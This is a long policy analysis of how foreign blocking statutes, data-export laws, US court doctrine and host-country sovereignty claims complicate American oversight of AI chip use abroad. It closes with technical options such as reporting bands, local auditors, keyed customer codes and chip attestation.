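An overseer can use these pages to find out which country's law it will have to deal with. They are less useful to the start-up, because the entry for its cluster would presumably list Germany, where the machines are, without showing that the provider's parent has to obey American orders.

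Each member state sets its own penalties for breaches of the Data Act, and the law is new and has little enforcement record. The Digital Omnibus would amend the Act, but the proposed text in Osborne Clarke's *Data Act* (2025) keeps protection against unlawful access among its aims.

### France's blocking statute

A *blocking statute* forbids people in a country to give certain information to foreign authorities or to obey certain foreign measures. France passed its statute in 1968 and widened it in 1980. Article 1 bis forbids anyone to request, seek or disclose economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information as evidence for foreign judicial or administrative proceedings, unless a treaty or another law allows it. Article 1 separately forbids disclosing information to foreign authorities if this could harm France's sovereignty, security or essential economic interests.

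Chip-hours are commercial or technical information. If the start-up's cluster were in Paris, an operator that sent them to BIS for an investigation would probably break Article 1 bis. A chip seller's ordinary customer check probably would not break it, because the seller is not gathering evidence for proceedings.

An individual faces up to six months in prison and a fine of €18,000, and a company faces a fine of €90,000. These fines are far smaller than the GDPR's maximum fines or the cost of losing a supply of AI chips.

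Since April 2022, a company that receives a foreign request has had to report it to SISSE, the French government's economic security office. SISSE gives an opinion within a month on whether the statute applies, and the company can show this opinion to the foreign court or agency.

The best-known conviction is that of a lawyer who tried to get information from a former director of a French insurer for a lawsuit in California over the failed insurer Executive Life. France's highest court upheld his €10,000 fine in 2007.

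### Articles 271 and 273 of the Swiss Criminal Code

Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code makes it an offence to act in Switzerland for a foreign state, without permission, where the act is reserved for a public authority. The usual penalty is up to three years in prison or a fine. Swiss law treats gathering evidence for foreign proceedings as an official act, even when a private person does it. An American inspector who counted chips in a Zurich data centre would break Article 271 unless the Swiss government had agreed, and a local employee who collected customer logs to satisfy an American order might break it too.

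Swiss courts have applied the article to an asset manager who gave American prosecutors client files on a USB stick to protect his own company. In 2021 the Federal Supreme Court upheld his conviction, which carried a fine of 10,000 francs. A company may generally hand over its own information to defend itself, but the court did not extend this to non-public information that identifies third parties. By that reasoning, a Zurich provider could more safely disclose how many chips it owns than who rents them.

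Article 273 of the Swiss Criminal Code forbids giving a business secret to a foreign authority or company, and it applies even outside Switzerland. A provider therefore cannot avoid it by having staff in Virginia open a file. If the secret is purely private, the customer can consent to the disclosure.

### China's data and secrecy laws

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. It makes no exception for harmless data, so it covers records of chip-hours. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would probably count as a law enforcement body when it investigates export offences. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law sets the same rule for personal information.

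A company that breaches Article 36 can be fined up to 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, the fine can reach 5 million yuan and the company can lose its business licence. Serious breaches of the personal information law can carry fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's revenue. China has published very few penalties under either article.

China's state-secrets law, revised in 2024, carries much heavier penalties, including long prison terms for giving secrets to foreigners. Officials have wide discretion over what counts as secret, so even the power readings of a cluster that runs workloads for a Chinese ministry could qualify.

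In March 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, also limited the supply of evidence abroad in intellectual-property cases, according to China Law & Practice's *Legislation roundup* (2025). Chinese authorities raided the American consultancy Mintz Group in 2023 and fined it $1.5 million under the Statistics Law, reportedly over supply-chain investigations, according to *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) by the law firm Debevoise.

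### China's measures against foreign jurisdiction

American companies run few clusters in China, so BIS will seldom want records held there. It is much more likely to ask about a Chinese customer of a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

China has two sets of rules that could affect that customer. The Ministry of Commerce's *Rules on Counteracting Unjustified Extra-territorial Application of Foreign Legislation and Other Measures* (2021) allow it to forbid compliance with foreign measures that stop Chinese companies from trading with third countries. This closely describes the November rule, under which an American regulation can prevent a Malaysian company from renting chips to a Chinese one. A Chinese company that meets such a restriction must report it to the ministry within 30 days.

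The State Council added a broader regulation, Order 835, in April 2026. The Ministry of Justice decides whether a foreign measure is "improper extraterritorial jurisdiction", partly by asking whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection to the conduct. The order, published by Xinhua as *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), forbids any organisation or individual to "implement or assist in implementing" such a measure. Chinese citizens and organisations can apply for an exemption, but the law firm CMS, in *State Council Decree 835*, found no public example of how an application would work.

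China has used Order 835 against requests for information twice, both times in EU investigations of foreign subsidies. The first, in May 2026, concerned Nuctech, which makes security scanners, and the second, in August, concerned the online retailer JD.com. Xinhua's *China voices opposition to EU's abuse of foreign subsidies rules* (2026) reports that a Commerce Ministry spokesperson complained that the EU had demanded extensive information from banks in China, some of it unrelated to the JD.com case. CMS notes that the JD.com announcement was meant only to limit the flow of information out of China, not to stop the investigation. The announcement did not specify which requests went too far.

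The ministry could likewise declare the American rule's customer checks, which BIS requires, improper. ByteDance would then need the ministry's permission to give Aolani proof of its ownership for a licence application. If China considered Aolani to be helping BIS, it could put Aolani on the "Malicious Entity List" that Order 835 created. China can freeze a listed company's assets and forbid Chinese companies to do business with it, so Aolani could lose ByteDance, the customer for whom it is expanding.

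Debevoise say in *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) that Order 835 arguably applies outside China, but that what foreign companies there must do in practice is unclear. They advise companies to make narrow requests and keep raw data in China where possible. A provider that asks a Chinese customer only where its ultimate parent is headquartered gives the ministry much less to object to than one that asks for a full list of shareholders.

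In their first response to the November rule, Chinese officials used terms from these regulations. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither statement announced a formal decision under Order 835.

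### Data-export rules in eight other countries

The table covers the five countries that the November rule singles out, followed by the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India. Their main data-export laws protect personal data, so they restrict sending names and login records abroad, but usually not chip-hours.

| Country | Main law | When personal data may leave | Maximum fine for most breaches |
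|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Personal Data Protection Law, 2022 | Equal protection abroad, adequate safeguards or consent | 2% of annual revenue |
| Malaysia | Personal Data Protection Act, 2010 | Similar law or adequate protection abroad, or an exception such as consent | 300,000 ringgit for an unlawful transfer, with up to two years in prison |
| Singapore | Personal Data Protection Act, 2012 | The recipient must give comparable protection | S$1 million or 10% of turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher |
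| Thailand | Personal Data Protection Act, 2019 | Adequate protection abroad, safeguards or an exception | 3 million baht, or 5 million for sensitive data |
| Brazil | General Data Protection Law, 2018 | Adequate protection, approved clauses, or cooperation between public investigators | 2% of revenue in Brazil, up to 50 million reais per breach |
| UAE | Federal Decree-Law 45 of 2021 | Adequate protection abroad, a contract or consent | Set by separate government decision |
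| Saudi Arabia | Personal Data Protection Law, 2021 | Adequate protection or safeguards, with no harm to national security | 5 million riyals |
| India | Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 | Allowed unless the government restricts the destination | 500 million rupees |

Small differences between these laws can greatly affect how easily a provider can disclose a customer file. Singapore's act largely exempts business contact information, so a provider there can disclose the name and work email address of a customer's contact person more easily than a provider in Frankfurt can. In Dubai's financial free zone, which has its own data protection law, a company must check that a public authority's request is valid and proportionate before handing over personal data.

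India's rules are the closest of the eight to a blocking statute. From May 2027, the government will be able to set conditions on making personal data available to a foreign state or its agencies, even where it allows ordinary commercial transfers to the same country. Indonesia, by contrast, agreed in a July 2025 trade framework to recognise the United States as a country with adequate data protection.

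A contract can still make chip-hours confidential, and official-secrets laws may protect them if the customer is a government. Host countries may also write new rules for data centres. Park (2026), in the South Korean outlet iNews24, cited a Reuters report that Malaysia was considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of advanced chips.

### How American courts treat a foreign prohibition

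American courts can order a company to produce records even if doing so is a crime in the country where the records are held. The leading case is *Aérospatiale* (1987), which arose from the crash of a French-built light aircraft in Iowa. The injured people sued two manufacturers owned by the French state and asked for documents. The manufacturers replied that the French blocking statute forbade them to answer, and that the plaintiffs should seek the evidence through the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty on obtaining evidence abroad.

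The Supreme Court held that the treaty was optional and that the blocking statute did not take away an American court's power to order production. It told judges to weigh the circumstances of each case, which is the older form of comity review that the CLOUD Act leaves in place. Judges consider some factors that the Act also lists, such as whether the information is available another way. They also look at how specific the request is and whether the information originated in the United States, and many consider whether the company has acted in good faith.

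Companies often lose when these factors favour the American side. In *Richmark* (1992), a Beijing company cited China's secrecy laws to avoid disclosing its assets to a creditor, and an appeals court upheld a penalty of $10,000 a day. In 2019, another appeals court upheld penalties of $50,000 a day against each of three Chinese banks that had refused to produce records for an investigation into North Korean sanctions evasion. BIS would rely on a similar national security interest in a case about AI chips.

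Companies are more likely to avoid disclosure when the information is available elsewhere. In *Volkswagen v. Valdez* (1995), people suing the German carmaker wanted its internal telephone book, and Volkswagen argued that German privacy law protected its employees' details. The Texas Supreme Court sided with Volkswagen, partly because the plaintiffs could get much of what they needed from other sources. A provider could make a similar argument if BIS wanted login records to find out who owns the start-up, since that information may be in the German company register.

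Sometimes a company goes further and argues that a foreign government compelled the conduct the company is on trial for. Chinese vitamin C makers said Chinese law had required them to coordinate export prices. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that American judges should respect a foreign government's account of its own law but need not treat it as conclusive. An appeals court nevertheless dismissed the case in 2021 and overturned a judgment of about $147 million. The argument is harder to make in a dispute over records if the foreign government could have permitted disclosure and the company never asked.

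A company therefore has to choose which law to break only when an American court insists on the records and accepts no substitute, and the foreign government refuses permission to disclose them. Before then, the company should apply for permission, offer less sensitive data and suggest that the two governments deal with each other directly. These efforts can reduce the penalty even if they fail. In a 1958 case about Swiss bank records, the Supreme Court held that a judge had gone too far in dismissing a company's whole lawsuit, since the company had tried in good faith to get permission.

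None of this helps much in a licence application, because BIS can refuse the licence if it does not get the information it wants, without a judge ever having to weigh the foreign law. BIS has sometimes made exceptions for such laws. In 2024 it created a scheme to approve trusted foreign data centres. BIS could require these data centres to list their current and potential customers unless there was a "legal prohibition" on doing so (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). The November rule would be easier to reconcile with foreign law if BIS gave licence applicants the same exception.

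### Are these laws seldom enforced?

American lawyers often argue that a foreign prohibition should carry little weight because the foreign government rarely enforces it. They have a good point about France, where one well-known conviction in more than fifty years, with a fine of €10,000, is unlikely to deter a large cloud company. The argument is weaker for Switzerland, whose highest court has upheld a conviction for handing client files to American prosecutors.

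China has used its sanctions countermeasures more often since April 2026, when Debevoise wrote that it had used them "relatively rarely". On 2 May, it issued the first order under its five-year-old 2021 rules, forbidding compliance with American sanctions on five oil refineries. On 15 May, it applied Order 835, then about a month old, to the Nuctech investigation. China is still selective, however. By August, according to CMS, it had put no company on the Malicious Entity List and had issued no order under Order 835 against a particular company or person.

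Private companies can also enforce these rules in Chinese courts. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* describes two lawsuits by Haiyue Energy, a state-controlled Chinese company that is not under American sanctions. Two American banks had failed to complete its payment of about $40 million to a Hong Kong company that the United States later sanctioned. Haiyue sued the banks' Chinese subsidiaries, and courts in Beijing and Shanghai agreed to hear the cases, which are still pending. A cloud company with a Chinese subsidiary could face a similar claim if it cut off a Chinese customer to comply with the November rule.

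The number of prosecutions is also a poor measure of how well these laws work, because it leaves out companies that refused a foreign request or sent it through official channels to avoid breaking the law. It is an even poorer guide for AI, since governments choose these cases for political reasons and Morrison Foerster count AI among the sensitive sectors that Chinese regulators focus on. Individual employees can also face prosecution. Even if Switzerland has convicted few people, a compliance officer in Zurich who could go to prison for up to three years has good reason to want written permission before sending BIS a customer file.

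## Sovereignty claims of the countries that host the data centres

The compliance officer in Zurich can get that permission only from the Swiss government, and a host government may refuse for reasons unrelated to privacy or trade secrets. Politicians usually call these reasons "sovereignty", a word that covers four separate claims:

- Foreign officials may not enforce their law on the host's soil.
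- The host should decide who uses the computing capacity there.
- Foreign control lets another government switch services off.
- Oversight is a cover for spying or commercial gain.

A measure that addresses one of these claims may do nothing for the others. For example, encrypting customer files helps against spying but does not help a country that fears losing its supply of chips.

### Enforcing foreign law on the host's soil

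A host country's sovereignty claim has the strongest legal basis, because under the *Lotus* judgment a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. An American official who wants to count chips in Johor therefore needs Malaysia's consent, even if every chip there is American. Almost every government makes this claim, and the United States would too if Chinese inspectors arrived at a data centre in Virginia.

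American officials do not dispute this, but they can reply that they ask for consent before they visit, and that refusing an export licence in Washington is not enforcement in Malaysia. Singapore has given such consent. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that BIS inspected goods, documents and compliance at Megaspeed in June 2025. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026 that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but can facilitate more such checks. This preserves the legal principle and gives BIS much of what it wants. The visit evidently did not settle the matter, since the United States blacklisted Megaspeed 17 months later.

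A host country may consent to oversight only because it fears losing access to chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has said it may lower a country's standing in the export system if the government tolerates evasion. Under international law, a treaty is void if a state signed it under threat of force, but most lawyers do not extend this rule to economic pressure, so such consent is probably valid.

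Malaysia has also used its own law to control AI chips. Since July 2025, anyone who wants to export, tranship or move a high-performance American AI chip through the country has needed a permit and has had to give the authorities 30 days' notice. Malaysian officials enforce the rule, so it doesn't raise the issue of foreign enforcement. But it applies only to chips that leave the country, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Johor needs no permit.

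### Deciding who may use the capacity

Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has made this claim more openly than most leaders. *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies, but not any condition that stopped companies from China or elsewhere investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. A week earlier, he had said that Malaysia was siding with neither power and would keep working with Chinese firms (The Straits Times, *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia's China ties*, 2026).

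The first argument for his position is that if Washington chooses the data centres' customers, Malaysia bears the burdens of an industry whose market it does not control. Mustaffa (2026) reported in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* that Malaysia has 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. Data centres and cloud computing brought in RM123.5 billion of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, or 35.2% of the national total. Malaysia supplies the land and electricity, and ByteDance's rental in Johor is not in itself an offence under Malaysian law.

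Anwar's distinction does not fit the November rule very well. He was describing a condition that American companies may export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. The November rule concerns chips that arrive in Malaysia and the people who use them. It is also lightest on American companies, which can supply their own Malaysian sites without the new country licence, and heaviest on the other companies that Anwar wants to protect.

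Malaysia's government has not defied the US chip rule. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also asked Washington to clarify its requirements so that Malaysia could pass them on to 117 approved projects (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026)). After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities, the trade ministry arranged for operators to be told not to host, lease space to or serve any of them. The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reports that by 6 December Prime Minister Anwar had told two ministers to meet chipmakers and assess the damage, and that tens of thousands of jobs could be affected.

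In reply, the United States argues that buyers accept conditions with the chips. No one is obliged to sell Malaysia an H100, and a company that buys one must follow US export law, much as a country that buys American fighter jets accepts limits on reselling them. The second American argument is that an unsupervised cluster can harm people in other countries. The International Court of Justice held in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949) that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. A host that learned of cyberattacks from a cluster in Johor could not defend itself by saying that the cluster's customers were a domestic matter.

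The argument that buyers accepted the conditions attached to the chips is stronger for new chips than for old ones. Many operators who rent to Chinese companies bought their chips while BIS still advised that such rentals fell outside its rules, and few had a real alternative to Nvidia.

The argument from harm supports restricting what customers do, but the November rule depends mainly on where they are headquartered. A defender would say that headquarters are a workable proxy for use, because outsiders can seldom verify what a job is for and Chinese law obliges companies to assist state intelligence work. That is persuasive for a huge training run, but much less so for a Chinese retailer that needs 800 chips to answer shoppers' questions.

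Host countries also object to how the United States sorts them into tiers for chip exports. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put ten EU members in its top tier and left out the other 17, including Poland. Each country outside the top tier faced a general cap of 790 million TPP up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, though some trusted companies could exceed it. A German company could therefore have bought chips for Frankfurt much more easily than for Warsaw, although both cities are in the EU single market. Two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, protested that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. They argued for equal treatment among allies but accepted that the United States may control its exports.

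Brazil has a similar complaint about the November rule. Queiroz (2026) wrote in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* that Washington can now approve or refuse sales on its own security criteria, and that this could affect a supercomputer the federal government wants to buy and data centres built under Redata, a Brazilian incentive scheme. The Brazilian government was still assessing the impact when Jornal de Brasília published *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Souza, in *Data center no Brasil*, gives ByteDance's data centre in the state of Ceará as the reason Washington wants to know who uses chips in Brazil.

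BIS has published little about why it chose these countries, which weakens its case. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the rule gives no country-by-country account of the evidence. This makes it harder for a listed government to work out why it was included and how to get off the list.

### Losing access to chips and services

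Host countries sometimes worry more that foreign officials may shut off a computing service than about what those officials may learn from it. European politicians often cite the case of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. President Trump imposed sanctions on its prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, and the Associated Press reported that May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court, but the episode still alarmed European governments because they buy the same services.

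In July 2026, an Indonesian official complained that other countries were weaponising technology chokepoints (Juwita, 2026, *Indonesia 'nowhere' in global AI supply chain, deputy minister says*). In late November, Dell and Supermicro told customers in four South-East Asian countries, including Thailand, that Nvidia had blocked delivery of their servers (Antara News, 2026, *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls*). Nobody outside Nvidia knew whether the halt was temporary.

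This is probably the best recent evidence for the claim. Nvidia's halt went further than the November rule, which requires a licence but leaves BIS free to grant it. Even a Thai hospital group with no Chinese connections would have had its servers held up. A nervous supplier may not apply for a licence, even if the overseeing state promises to judge each application fairly.

The US government has responded that reliable partners need not worry. Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, said that only trusted partners would keep their access to American technology (Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026)). He thereby concedes the host countries' point, since the US government decides who is trusted.

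Indonesia and Singapore have responded by trying to earn that trust. Singapore's digital minister asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses, Ng (2026) reported in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*. Nvidia attributed 22% of its revenue to Singapore, but only 1% of the chips sold through the country stayed there, according to 2025 figures that Tham cites. Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, told operators to learn who their customers are and what they use the computing for. Her ministry calls the second check "Know Your Customer's Workload". It is more intrusive than the American rule in one respect, because it covers every customer's use and not only the headquarters of large customers.

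The damage from a cut-off depends on what stops. If an American cloud company ends its service, the customer loses its computing the same day. If only chip deliveries stop, the installed chips keep running, but the country's share of world capacity shrinks. World capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so a country that got no new chips for two years would end up with roughly an eleventh of its former share (1 ÷ 3.3² ≈ 0.09). The effect of losing spare parts or software updates falls somewhere between these two.

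### Spying and commercial advantage

Brazil has a particular reason to take this claim seriously. In 2013, documents leaked by the former US intelligence contractor Edward Snowden indicated that the US National Security Agency had spied on Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company. American officials said that they did not steal trade secrets for American companies. A Brazilian minister who hears that BIS wants a list of large computing customers could reasonably recall this episode.

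French senators pursued the same worry in an inquiry into public procurement. The inquiry held the June 2025 hearing at which Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, could not guarantee to keep data from the American authorities. He added that no such disclosure had ever happened and that Microsoft resists unfounded requests. His answer showed that American law can override a company's promise about where data will stay, but it was not evidence of spying. Any honest executive of an American cloud company would have had to say much the same.

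China has gone further and alleged security risks in the hardware itself. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips and claimed that tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and the regulator published no technical evidence of them.

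The accusation conflated three functions: confirming which country a chip is in, revealing what its user is computing, and turning the chip off. The first does not entail the second, and neither requires the third. A host can fairly reply that it has no easy way to check which of these a sealed chip can do. The worry will grow if Congress requires location checks. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July 2026 senators planned to add three bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill. The Chinese embassy responded by accusing Washington of "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology.

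Statements and deals by American officials have done the most to strengthen the claim about commercial advantage. In August 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell H20 chips in China in return for 15% of the revenue, which made it look as though the security restriction could be lifted for money. BIS now considers direct sales of some more powerful chips to China case by case, while it requires licences for chips going to Singapore.

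On 20 November 2026, President Trump said that American companies building data centres abroad would face "a tremendous tax". He named a project in Finland that he would not allow, and admitted that he had not yet told his own officials about the tax (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). Daly and Cooper (2026), in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, reported that he gave no details of enforcement and wanted companies to build in the United States. He also believes that the most advanced AI must stay in American hands, according to Rainey (2026), in *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies*. Finland is an EU and NATO member, so concern about smuggling to China is unlikely to explain his objection to the project there. A host government could reasonably conclude that the US government wants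 the data-centre industry itself, in addition to the information.

Such a tax would also make oversight harder. Washington can order an American company's headquarters to disclose records, but it would lose that option if local or Chinese companies built the next sites instead.

American officials still have a serious case, because the misuse they describe is real. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, one of the blacklisted companies, had run Nvidia chips in Johor for the Chinese technology group Alibaba. US export law also generally obliges officials to keep licence information confidential. A mixed motive does not make a request unlawful, and a host country can judge each request by its contents. Hourly logs of an AI developer's training runs have great commercial value, unlike the location of a customer's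 headquarters, so a host would be right to ask why an export regulator needs the logs.

### France's rules on foreign ownership

France has the best-known scheme for keeping foreign governments away from cloud data. SecNumCloud is a security qualification that the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards to cloud services. The 2022 version added protection against non-European law. To qualify, a provider must:

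- have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in the EU;
- limit any single non-EU shareholder to 24% of its capital and voting rights, and all of them together to 39%;
- store and process customer data in the EU;
- prevent non-EU suppliers from gaining access to that data.

These conditions address the weakness that Carniaux's answer exposed. An American company with a 20% stake and no access to the systems would usually lack the control over data that a CLOUD Act order requires. If the Berlin start-up had rented from such a provider, US authorities would have had no American headquarters to send their order to.

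SecNumCloud allows American technology. S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales, runs Google's cloud software in France and obtained the SecNumCloud qualification in December 2025. Google cannot open the customers' files, but S3NS depends on Google for updates. The arrangement therefore protects customers much better against disclosure of their data than against a cut-off of American technology.

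American companies also offer their own "sovereign" regions with European subsidiaries and staff, such as Amazon's in Brandenburg. These improve on ordinary European regions, where the engineer who answers an alarm at night may be in Seattle or Hyderabad, an analyst at theCUBE Research told Anthony (2026) in *Scientific simulation meets AI sovereignty and the CLOUD Act*. The analyst's team graded 40 offerings from seven large cloud companies and found that none offered a solution to the CLOUD Act. Local staff can make it harder for a parent company to obtain a file, but an American court may still decide that the parent controls the records as long as it owns the subsidiary.

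### The EU scheme and the Cloud and AI Development Act

The EU has tried for years to agree on a common cloud security certificate, known as EUCS. Earlier drafts reserved the highest level for providers with European headquarters and protection from foreign law, as France wanted. The Netherlands and several other members feared higher prices and less choice, and the draft of March 2024 dropped those requirements. Under that draft, customers could use the certificate to judge how well a provider keeps out hackers, but not whether the provider must obey an American order.

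The Commission has been more demanding as a buyer. In October 2025 it published a framework for scoring the sovereignty of the cloud services it buys. Supply chain counts for 20% of the score and legal jurisdiction for 10%, so a European provider that uses Nvidia chips loses points for them, though they would not count against it under a certification like SecNumCloud. The framework's top level allows no critical dependence on non-EU suppliers, which rules out almost any large AI cluster in Europe today.

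The Cloud and AI Development Act could turn some of this into law. The Commission announced it in April 2025, aiming to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and to secure EU-based cloud capacity for highly critical uses. It is not yet law, and any final text needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. The member states disagreed over ownership in the EUCS talks and are likely to do so again.

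The two aims conflict, because tripling capacity quickly means buying many American chips, which would give BIS more influence over European data centres. Rules for critical public services would also not cover most private customers. The Berlin start-up could keep renting from the American provider in Frankfurt, and the provider's headquarters would still receive the order for the start-up's file.

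### Local owners and non-American chips

Local ownership removes the simplest way for American authorities to order a provider to hand over data, but a local company that does business abroad can still fall under the jurisdiction of foreign courts. In 2025 an Ontario judge ordered OVHcloud, a French provider, to produce data stored in France, Britain and Australia for a Canadian police investigation, although French officials had warned that compliance would break France's blocking statute. To stay outside the jurisdiction of American courts, a provider has to give up American owners, customers and offices, and perhaps American investors.

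The chips are harder to replace. Even JUPITER, the publicly owned European supercomputer at Jülich in Germany, runs on about 24,000 Nvidia superchips. European-designed chips made by TSMC with American equipment would only partly reduce the dependence, because the foreign direct product rule can cover them when they are powerful enough and going to a restricted customer or country.

Chinese chips are the main alternative to American ones, and the United States has tried to discourage their use too. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could breach American export rules because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. That same month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that a project in Malaysia would deploy 3,000 Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the remarks about a day later. A host country that switched to Chinese chips would depend on Beijing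 instead of Washington, and China has its own laws on secrecy and data.

| Arrangement in the host country | Can a US order reach the customer records? | Do US export rules cover the chips? |
|---|---|---|
| American provider, ordinary local region | Yes, through the parent | Yes |
| American provider, "sovereign" region | Probably, if the parent controls the subsidiary | Yes |
| Local owner running American cloud software | Only if US courts have authority over the owner | Yes, and updates also come from the US |
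| Local owner, own software, Nvidia chips | Only if US courts have authority over the owner | Yes |
| Local owner, Huawei chips | Only if US courts have authority over the owner | The US says they may |

An American provider remains subject to US disclosure orders and export rules if it moves data from Virginia to Frankfurt. Foreign ownership of the provider can block a disclosure order, but the export rules still apply. A French-owned operator in Frankfurt that wants another 1,000 H100s must still find out whether the chips will serve a large customer with a Chinese parent, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can ask for that customer's name when the operator applies for a licence.

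## Technical ways to answer with less data

BIS doesn't always need that name. A reliable yes or no from Frankfurt on whether any large customer triggers the licence requirement would often be enough. But it is hard to give BIS a reason to believe the answer when the records behind it stay in Germany. Methods that rely on people and institutions could start within months, while several that rely on chips or mathematics are still prototypes.

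### Bands and thresholds

The simplest way to disclose less is to round. The Berlin start-up used about 8.2 × 10²⁴ operations, but the provider could report only that the job fell between 5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵. A competitor who obtained the report would learn much less about the start-up's model, and a regulator would still know that the job was under the EU's threshold.

The reporting bands have to be narrower than the whole range below the threshold. Suppose the start-up runs the same job in Frankfurt, Johor and São Paulo, and each provider reports only "below 10²⁵". The total could be anything up to 3 × 10²⁵, so the reports don't show whether the three jobs together crossed the threshold. If each provider instead reports a band that starts at 5 × 10²⁴, the total must be at least 3 × 5 × 10²⁴ = 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. In general, a band that starts at one third of the threshold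 will expose any job that reaches the threshold in three equal parts.

A provider can also report only the customers above a threshold. The November rule roughly does this already, since customers with fewer than 759 H100s are seldom relevant to it. An overseer would still want a report from providers with nothing to declare, because otherwise it couldn't tell whether they had found no large customers or hadn't checked.

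Neither method needs new technology, but both depend on the provider's honesty. Bands also reveal more over time, because a customer's move to a higher band shows when it expanded. If a site has only one very large tenant, leaving out the tenant's name does little to hide who it is.

### A local auditor

An auditor in the host country can read the whole file and pass on only a conclusion. BIS would write a question, such as whether any customer above the threshold has a Chinese ultimate parent, and Germany's export control office would approve it. The auditor would then examine the records in Frankfurt and reply "yes", "no" or "could not determine", keeping the working papers in Germany.

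Independent auditing is familiar, but nobody has set it up for AI chips. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) discuss using auditors accredited by BIS, and note that no such accreditation exists yet. The auditors could review a company's customer checks or measure how much capacity a cloud provider has given each customer. Avellar and Grunewald expect both to be moderately effective, and consider the capacity audits more intrusive.

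However, their auditors would work for the overseeing state and, after a site inspection, would upload photographs and inventory records to a BIS database. A host government might see little difference between that and admitting BIS itself. The host would more easily accept an auditor that it licenses and that sends only a conclusion, but BIS would find that auditor harder to trust. Letting both governments approve the auditor, and either one dismiss it, might be a workable compromise.

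Auditors can also be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 American indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly put non-working replicas with copied serial numbers in place of servers that had gone to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. An auditor therefore has to check that the machines run.

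Yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if the overseer is allowed to keep asking. Ten questions like "more than this many chip-hours?" can narrow a range by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which would give BIS nearly the exact figure. The two governments would need to agree on the list of questions beforehand and limit how often BIS can repeat them.

### Codes in place of names

The coded reports that Seferis and Fist proposed add up correctly only if every provider uses the same code for the same customer. Providers could produce that code by running the customer's company number through the same *hash function*, which turns any text into a string that nobody can feasibly reverse. But an official could still identify a German customer by hashing every number in the German company register, which would take seconds, and looking for a match.

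A secret key prevents this. The provider sends the ultimate parent's company number to a German authority, which combines it with the key and returns a code. BIS sees the code and the computing total. If the total looks suspicious, BIS asks a German court to order the provider to name the customer.

With three host countries, each authority can apply its own key in turn by raising a number to a secret power. The order does not matter, since (gᵃ)ᵇ = (gᵇ)ᵃ, so the same company gets the same code in Frankfurt, Johor and São Paulo. No authority can work out the code alone. Cryptographers have used this technique for decades, but no government is known to use it for compute customers, and undetected shell companies would still defeat it.

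### Attestation by chips

An *attestation* is a signed statement from a chip or server about its identity, software or state. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key. A verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip measures its own firmware and signs the measurements together with that number. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with the expected ones. The random number prevents an operator from replaying an old answer.

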